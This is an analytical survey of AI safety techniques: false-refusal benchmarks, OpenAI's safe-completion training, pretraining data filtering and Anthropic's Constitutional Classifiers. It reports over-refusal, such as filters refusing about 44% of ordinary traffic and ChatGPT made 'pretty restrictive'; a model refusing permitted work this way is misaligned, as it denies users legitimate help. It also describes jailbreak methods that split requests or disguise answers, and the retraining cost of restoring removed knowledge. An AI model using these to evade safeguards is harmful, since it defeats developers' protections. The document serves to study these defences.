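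Newer models score close to the maximum on XSTest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, all between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1. The same six ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so a high XSTest score is weak evidence of how a model handles such requests. It may also be weak evidence about false refusals, because the prompts have been public since 2023 and each is a single English sentence that a person can easily see is harmless. Many real requests are harder to classify because the same information could serve a good or a bad purpose.

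### Judging the answer instead of the request

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details. The model fully answered the version worded like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. One of these responses must have been a mistake, and which one depends on whether the details were dangerous.

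OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a different, two-stage method that it calls safe-completion. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a sensitive request and OpenAI's policy for that kind of content, then writes out its reasoning and a response. Another model discards the unsafe responses. GPT-5 then learns from the remaining examples, without the policy in the prompt, to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives.

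The second stage is reinforcement learning, with this reward for each response:

r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 (serious policy violation) to 1 (full compliance), and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative that serves the user's purpose. The table applies the formula to four possible responses to one borderline request, using invented scores.

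| Response | s | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Complete dangerous instructions | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A bare refusal gets little reward, so training pushes the model to explain its refusal and offer an alternative. Complete dangerous instructions get no reward, however useful they are. But because the safety score is graded, a response with a mild violation can get a higher reward than a fully safe but less helpful one, as in the third row. How often this happens depends on how heavily the scoring model penalizes mild violations.

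OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old rule forbade advice or instructions for it, while the new one depends on whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable. Intent still matters, since the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They sampled about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four responses to each. A reasoning model then graded the responses against OpenAI's policies. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think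 the additional failures were probably minor.

They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking responded safely more often, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so the smaller gains in the first experiment are better evidence about the method.

Safe responses also became more helpful. In the controlled experiment, their helpfulness scores for malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Much of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety information at least one point more. Human judgements are more persuasive. OpenAI showed reviewers pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts without giving them its policy. In the controlled comparison, they found the safe-completion response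 more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses and 87% of the refusal-trained ones as safe.

The models differed most in how severe their failures were. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A model that habitually leaves out detail will presumably leave some out even when it answers a prompt it shouldn't.

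*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for steering a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing its decision to refuse. OpenAI's method also changes that decision, so it depends more on the model's judgement of how much detail is safe.

### Conversations about self-harm and distress

That judgement is especially difficult when a user is in distress. A flat refusal may leave a suicidal person without help, while a sympathetic answer can confirm a delusion or supply information about suicide methods. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to handle such conversations better, with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI claims in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that responses falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common.

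OpenAI measured the change in three ways, with two different models as the baseline.

| Area | Estimated fall in ChatGPT traffic, against August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Automated test, August's GPT-5 to October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% acceptable |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% acceptable |
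| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% acceptable |

The headline claim comes from the first column. OpenAI published the relative falls but not the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell whether failures fell from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Under its guidelines, a response could also count as a failure for not pointing the user towards help, even if nothing in it was dangerous. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and it warns that small changes in how it detects them can noticeably change the results.

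The clinicians' ratings rely less on OpenAI's own systems. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so the difference between a good and a bad response was often unclear even to specialists. The reviewers came from a network whose members had helped OpenAI write ideal responses, so they were less independent than outside reviewers would be.

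The jump from 27% to 92% in the automated test probably deserves the least weight, although it looks the most impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Testing a model on its own failures guarantees it a low score, and almost any different model would then look better. The gains were smaller on OpenAI's older self-harm tests. The share of acceptable responses rose from 80.5% to 89.0% when users sought instructions for self-harm, and from 87.4% to 93.3% when they expressed an intent to harm themselves. On these deliberately difficult cases, the update removed a little under half of the failures.

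Neither document gives a false-refusal rate, but some loss of usefulness seems likely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that month that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, quotes him as saying that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems, and that OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases.

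### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, judged GPT-5 less favourably. Its researchers sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. As Quinn reports, they rated 63 of GPT-5's responses harmful (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), CCDH claimed that safe-completion prevents unsafe output less effectively than the earlier refusals.

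The gap of 11 responses is weak evidence on its own. If the two sets of responses were independent samples, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Both models received the same prompts, so comparing their responses prompt by prompt could make the result more convincing. The difference in encouragement is far too large to be due to chance, but it is harder to interpret because an offer of safer help also keeps a conversation going.

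CCDH's conclusion about safe-completion is stronger than its comparison supports, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. Yet OpenAI's controlled experiment doesn't refute it. Yuan and colleagues reported separate results for wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm. They also tested reasoning models, although OpenAI used safe-completion for GPT-5's chat version too.

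OpenAI's October figures offer some indirect support for CCDH. For self-harm, OpenAI reported 65% fewer failures than August's GPT-5 and 52% fewer than GPT-4o. If both figures applied to the same conversations, August's GPT-5 would have failed about 1.4 times as often as GPT-4o, compared with CCDH's ratio of 1.2. This is weak evidence, because the two OpenAI figures come from different conversations and different judges. A direct comparison of August's GPT-5 with GPT-4o would resolve the question, but neither October document includes one.

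OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested the models through the API, without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, and that the results didn't reflect its October improvements. The distinction between the API and ChatGPT is fair, since OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced parental controls and a system for sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models. But neither would protect someone using another company's product built on the API, so the reply is a better defense of ChatGPT than of the model.

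CCDH had also found failures inside ChatGPT. On 16 September, its researchers held two conversations from an account registered to a fictional 13-year-old, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* counts a response as harmful if it could enable such behaviour or presents it as normal. In several of the published examples, the model said it would keep its answer safe, then gave what CCDH considered harmful content with warnings or an educational framing. Safe-completion would be expected to fail in this way, by giving a partial answer that still contains too much. The researchers sometimes gave a harmless-sounding reason for their requests and selected the 20 worst responses, so the test shows that these failures occurred but not how often. The test also predates the October update.

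A single message may not give the model enough information to judge the risk. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise dangers that become clear only over time, and limited them to self-harm and harm to others. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary chats, but the tests don't show how the summaries affect people with harmless questions about suicide, such as students or worried friends, who are more likely to be wrongly refused.

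## Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous material from the training data

Safety tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so anyone who defeats the tuning can still get at that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether removing documents from the training data could stop a model from learning dangerous biology. Models trained on the filtered data knew far less about the subject than an unfiltered one. They also withstood over ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best existing methods, although even that much retraining is cheap.

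### A blocklist, then a classifier

The researchers had more than 400 million documents to screen, so they needed a first pass that used very little compute. They searched the text of each document for about 6,000 blocklisted terms, which a Meta language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, went straight into the training data.

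A small classifier can then check the documents that the blocklist flags. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled examples, some labelled by experts. It estimates the probability that a document contains unwanted material, and the pipeline deletes the document if that probability is above a threshold. For example, a leaflet on covering your cough might contain blocked terms such as "pathogens", but the classifier should let it through. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

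The team trained three versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and other high-quality text. The versions differed in what the team removed:

| Version | General documents removed | Later documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42%, by blocklist alone | 4.96%, by blocklist and classifier |
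| Strong filter | 8.42%, by blocklist alone | 9.36%, by blocklist alone |

The blocklist did most of the filtering in both filtered models, and the classifier only saved some of the later documents from removal. The filtered models were trained on a little of their remaining text more than once to keep the amount of training equal.

A filter this crude deletes a lot of harmless biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the classifier has a precision of only 44% at a recall of 98%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much so that they would miss as few dangerous documents as possible.

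### What the filtered models knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The researchers trained the baseline only until it scored about 50%.

In one version of the test, the prompt leaves out the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models scored no better than chance on this version. They scored somewhat higher when the prompt included the options, but still below the baseline. A model can sometimes pick the right option from a list without knowledge of the subject, so the version without options is probably the better measure of that knowledge.

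The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology. They tested general knowledge, common sense and the ability to complete a passage.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on the documents they had used to build the blocklist, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The main comparison was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes a chosen subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking.

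### Missing knowledge and refusal

The researchers also trained the models on Wikipedia text with no connection to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change. The model with circuit breaking still contained the dangerous knowledge, so even training on harmless text could make it available again, whereas the filtered models had little of it to recover.

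Ordinary further training can undo both refusal training and circuit breaking. Limits on a model's knowledge, by contrast, remain in place when someone downloads its weights.

A vaccine researcher using a filtered model would also find the same gaps as an attacker, whereas a refusal can depend on who is asking and why.

Removing knowledge from a model's training data doesn't necessarily make the model decline questions that require it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. When they asked the resulting models common health questions, some answers were fluent but false, including one that described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer. Developers would still need to teach a filtered model when to decline.

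The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction tuning, so the study measured their knowledge rather than how often they gave harmful responses. Its results can't be compared directly with refusal scores for chatbots.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such a passage itself, so this weakness matters more as chatbots search the web more often.

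Circuit breaking worked better here, because it prevented models from answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. *Deep Ignorance* therefore recommends combining the two methods, which together resisted the tested attacks better overall than either did alone. The combination still failed when the researchers both retrained the model on biology and supplied the relevant passage.

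### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, using filtered data for one model in each pair.

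Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because it counts only the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

The filtered model showed no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code or harmless questions about chemistry and biology.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien called Anthropic's results similar to his own team's. Both teams' filters reduced the measured knowledge, but Anthropic's removed only a third of it, while those in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly all of it on the test without answer options. This difference may be largely because Anthropic chose a threshold that preserved useful abilities, while O'Brien and colleagues accepted heavy over-filtering. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored lower to begin with, which makes its result harder to interpret.

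Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier doesn't always make a good filter. Of the six kinds they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check what a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data, and the smaller classifier worked better alone. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real training data.

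### Does filtering still work on larger models?

Several experiments in 2026 found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared two ways of removing medical text. Document filtering deleted whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, while token filtering removed only the medical words and phrases within them. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a document-filtered model, and about a seven-thousandth to match a token-filtered one. Token filtering also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

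Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised type of computer code from the training data. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on these subjects and stayed small on others. They also trained a single model with a removable module for each subject, which performed much like a set of separately filtered models. A developer could keep the virology module for trusted researchers and remove it for everyone else. This would avoid filtering's main drawback for legitimate users, but only if the developer kept control of the complete model.

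These models are much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Larger models can learn more from each example, so they may need more thorough filtering, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this question as unresolved. A filter that misses 2% of dangerous documents might be adequate for a small model but not for a large one.

### The price of restoring the knowledge

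O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time. *Deep Ignorance* responds to this kind of objection by pointing to the cost of the training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble than this harmless proxy.

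That defence fails when the removed data is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but barely affected their performance on other proteins. However, most of the relevant sequences are public, and training on them restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. This is the clearest contrary result of 2026, though it concerns biological sequences rather than written knowledge.

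Estimates of how much training is needed vary widely. In the table, "restored" means that a filtered model predicts the removed kind of data as well as an unfiltered one.

| Study | Model size | Material removed | Training that restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology articles from Wikipedia | 85 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents from the web | 0.1 million tokens |
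| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

The second row comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used the training settings that restored each model's performance fastest. O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate, so a better-tuned attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models might need far fewer than 305 million tokens. But a model may learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer difficult medical questions, so the very low figure in the second row could exaggerate how much useful knowledge returned.

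Glarou and Jaggi also made filtering more durable by periodically adjusting the model during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Restoring its performance then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The adjustments did little additional damage to the model's general abilities.

It is unclear whether filtering becomes harder to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more training to recover what was filtered out, even as a share of their original training. Rathi and Radford found that in language models, this share fell as the models got larger.

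### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Some researchers argue that a model needs dangerous knowledge to refuse precisely. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, kept hazardous biology in the training data but put a marker before it. They trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. In normal use, the company running the model never supplies the marker.

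With ordinary refusal training, the main model refused 94.7% of hazardous questions and 48.2% of harmless questions about virology. The marker method lowered these rates to 87.9% and 30.1%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, although the relationship was only moderate. The experiment didn't include a model trained on filtered data. The marker method assumes that the company keeps the weights private, so it is a possible alternative to filtering for hosted chatbots but not for open-weight models.

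Rathi and Radford trained filtered models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The document filtering used in *Deep Ignorance* may have the same drawback, but the paper did not test refusal.

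The two sets of results are compatible. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can refuse all questions on a subject by recognising that the material is unfamiliar. But their filtered models were poor at distinguishing one medical field from another. A model with no knowledge of virology might similarly refuse every virology question, because it can't tell a dangerous question from a student's homework question.

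### Which harms can a filter separate?

Filtering works best on facts that appear in few documents and are hard to work out from anything else. But in earlier experiments, models trained on data with toxic and generally harmful text removed were sometimes easier to push into harmful behaviour after safety tuning than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* tested versions of one such model and found no consistent advantage in resisting retraining. The paper's tentative explanation is that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a propensity, such as a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests.

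Rathi and Radford offer the plausible reason that a model trained without toxic text has still seen the words that make up an insult in other contexts. The same reasoning probably applies to fraud and manipulation. A fake bank message can use the same sentences as a real one, so no list of terms would separate them, and deleting everything similar would remove a large part of ordinary business writing.

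Broad categories of harm can persist in image generators despite filtering. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a generator trained on real photographs that had all passed a safety filter still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time. Later training on only safe images raised the unsafe rate of the models tested. Images and text may differ here, but the result fits the pattern for toxic language.

The boundary is less clear for technical skills such as hacking. Roland and colleagues could remove knowledge found in cybersecurity papers, but a model might learn some of the same skills from ordinary programming material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes this as an open question for filtering in general, because models can sometimes infer things that no single training document states.

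The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns of high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality. Commercial filtering can also be much narrower than filtering in the experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and defers filters for specific harms to future models.

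## Constitutional Classifiers: a filter tested by thousands of hours of attack

Mistakes in a training-data filter stay in the finished model, but a content filter around the model is easier to correct because the developer can retrain it without changing the model. Anthropic, which doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, built a content filter to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first generation of the filter, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the second.

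In both papers, the main test of the filter is whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur would need accurate, detailed answers to many questions to make such a weapon, and couldn't check those answers for errors. An attack that works on only one question would be of little use to this person, but one that works on nearly all of them would in effect give them a model without safeguards.

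The first generation came in two versions. A strict prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. A lighter version refused few harmless requests, but in its paper, Anthropic tested it only with automated attacks. When Anthropic later opened a filtered model to the public, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

### From written rules to training examples

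The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that describe which content to block and which to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

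Anthropic uses language models to turn these rules into training data. One model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes requests on each subject in the rules, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. A second model discards any refusals. Programs then translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a third model invents new attacks. Finally, the researchers add a large set of harmless requests from contractors.

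If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the rules and generate new examples without collecting real conversations about weapons. The rules on allowed content matter as much as the prohibitions, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might learn to block all chemistry. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* similarly learned to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

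### A score for every token

The first generation has two classifiers, both made by fine-tuning Claude models that are smaller than or the same size as the model they protect. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier checks the response as Claude writes it, so users can read the text as it appears instead of waiting for the whole response. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full response will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

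Training the output classifier means minimising this loss:

L = λ × L_NTP(t_1:T) + Σ_T′ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t_1:T′))

Here t_1:T is a response of T tokens, and y is 1 if the whole response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The classifier's estimate after the first T′ tokens is p, and the sum runs over every position from 1 to T. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. For a harmful response, an estimate of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.30. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps the classifier keep its general knowledge of language. λ sets the weight of L_NTP.

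In use, a single high score ends the response, whatever the later scores would have been. Sharma and colleagues therefore change how they calculate p as training proceeds:

p = (1 − ω) × σ(z_T′) + ω × max σ(z_τ), for τ up to T′

The raw score at each position is z, and σ converts it to a probability. At the start of training, ω is 0, so the loss at each position uses that position's own score. ω rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, after which the loss at each position uses only the highest score so far. Suppose the probabilities for a harmless response are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Late in training, the 0.9 increases the loss at the third position as well as the second, which teaches the classifier to avoid brief false alarms. Using the highest score from the beginning can make training unstable, because the loss then adjusts only the highest-scoring position.

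### The prototype and its 183 attackers

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its rules covered all four kinds of weapons. Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that got answers to all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the effort is usually described as "over 3,000 hours".

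A language model judged each answer against a list of key points from an unguarded model's answers. An attack counted as successful on a question if its answer earned at least half the unguarded model's average score. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

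Some of these successes were probably scored too highly. Participants often replaced the question with a vaguer, more innocent one, or got the model to write very long answers that happened to contain enough of the listed points. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how useful partial success would be to an attacker. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. The chance of getting detailed answers for all steps of a ten-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They offer this model only as an illustration. It treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker might find a missing step elsewhere.

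The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. A filter this strict blocks many attacks simply because it refuses so many requests of all kinds. The red-teaming shows that a filter can resist skilled attackers for a long time, but it doesn't show that a filter lenient enough for a product could do the same.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the filter with safety tuning on a sample of the attackers' prompts. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no training to refuse and 14% against the ordinary safety-tuned one. Adding the input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%, so nearly all the protection on these prompts came from the filter. The rates without a filter were probably low because the attackers had reworded many questions until they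 no longer asked for much that was dangerous.

### A lighter version and a public challenge

For the lighter version, Anthropic narrowed the rules to chemical weapons, greatly expanded the list of allowed content and based the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It then tested the system with thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks, including types not covered by the training examples. The attack success rate fell from 86% with safety tuning alone to 4.4% with the filter.

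In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

The 4.4% figure comes from attacks that did not adapt to this filter after each failure. The researchers also chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false refusals, so the filter may perform slightly worse on new attacks.

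People who could adapt did better. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who passed at least one question and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used an attack that Anthropic considered borderline.

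The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants got automatic feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas an amateur weapon-maker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, but in a real product it could have investigated users who kept triggering the filter and retrained the filter on their attacks. Even so, participants found a universal jailbreak with roughly as much effort as the prototype had withstood.

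### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing revealed two general weaknesses in the first generation. Attackers could spread a harmful request across harmless-looking parts of a longer text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the answer made little sense without the request. Separate input and output classifiers are poorly suited to both attacks because the output classifier doesn't receive the request.

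These disguises also made Claude less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter might therefore receive a wrong answer. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that lowers the score less.

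Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks the response together with the request as Claude writes it. It found more of the disguised answers but used about 50% more computing power than the two separate classifiers. To reduce the computing power needed, the researchers split the work into two stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which decided whether to block it. The first stage could raise many false alarms because each one led to a second check rather than a refusal. With newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement needed less than a fifth of the single exchange classifier's computing power.

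### Reading the model's activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude has already calculated. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

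Here ψ_t contains the activations at token t, W contains the weights, b is a constant and σ turns the total into a probability. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A simple probe makes too many mistakes, so the researchers changed its training in two ways. First, they averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word couldn't trigger the filter. Second, they gave each position in the text a weight:

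w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_t′ / τ)

The averaged score at position t is z̄_t, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. With τ = 1, the value they used, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. Uneven weights help because each exchange has only one label. A harmful response may begin with a harmless introduction, and equal weights would penalize the probe for correctly scoring that introduction as harmless. With uneven weights, the introduction hardly counts, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

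The probe and the larger classifier also tended to miss different attacks. Their scores on a set of jailbreaks were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining them blocked more attacks than either did alone. But the researchers chose the best mixture using the same attacks on which they reported the result.

In the production version, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model. Filters that companies supply to other developers generally can't rely on access to a model's activations.

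### What 1,700 hours of testing found

Anthropic again paid people to attack each version, this time with eight questions about the four kinds of weapons. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as a single attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table shows their results. "First generation" is a later version of the original design, with separate input and output classifiers and rules on all four kinds of weapons.

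| System | Compute used by the filter (first generation = 100) | Share of live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 |

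The new filter's clearest improvement is that it uses less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it needs roughly 1% of the computation used to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic gets its 87% drop by comparing the production version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 points from 2025, which came from a small sample and different rules. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused less. The table counts all refusals, including correct ones, so the filter wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic.

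The production version's lower vulnerability rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If it and the first-generation system were equally vulnerable, a result this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for judging the request and response together is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that large in their favour would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. Both calculations treat the attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one person may make many attempts with the same idea. The questions and payments also changed between campaigns.

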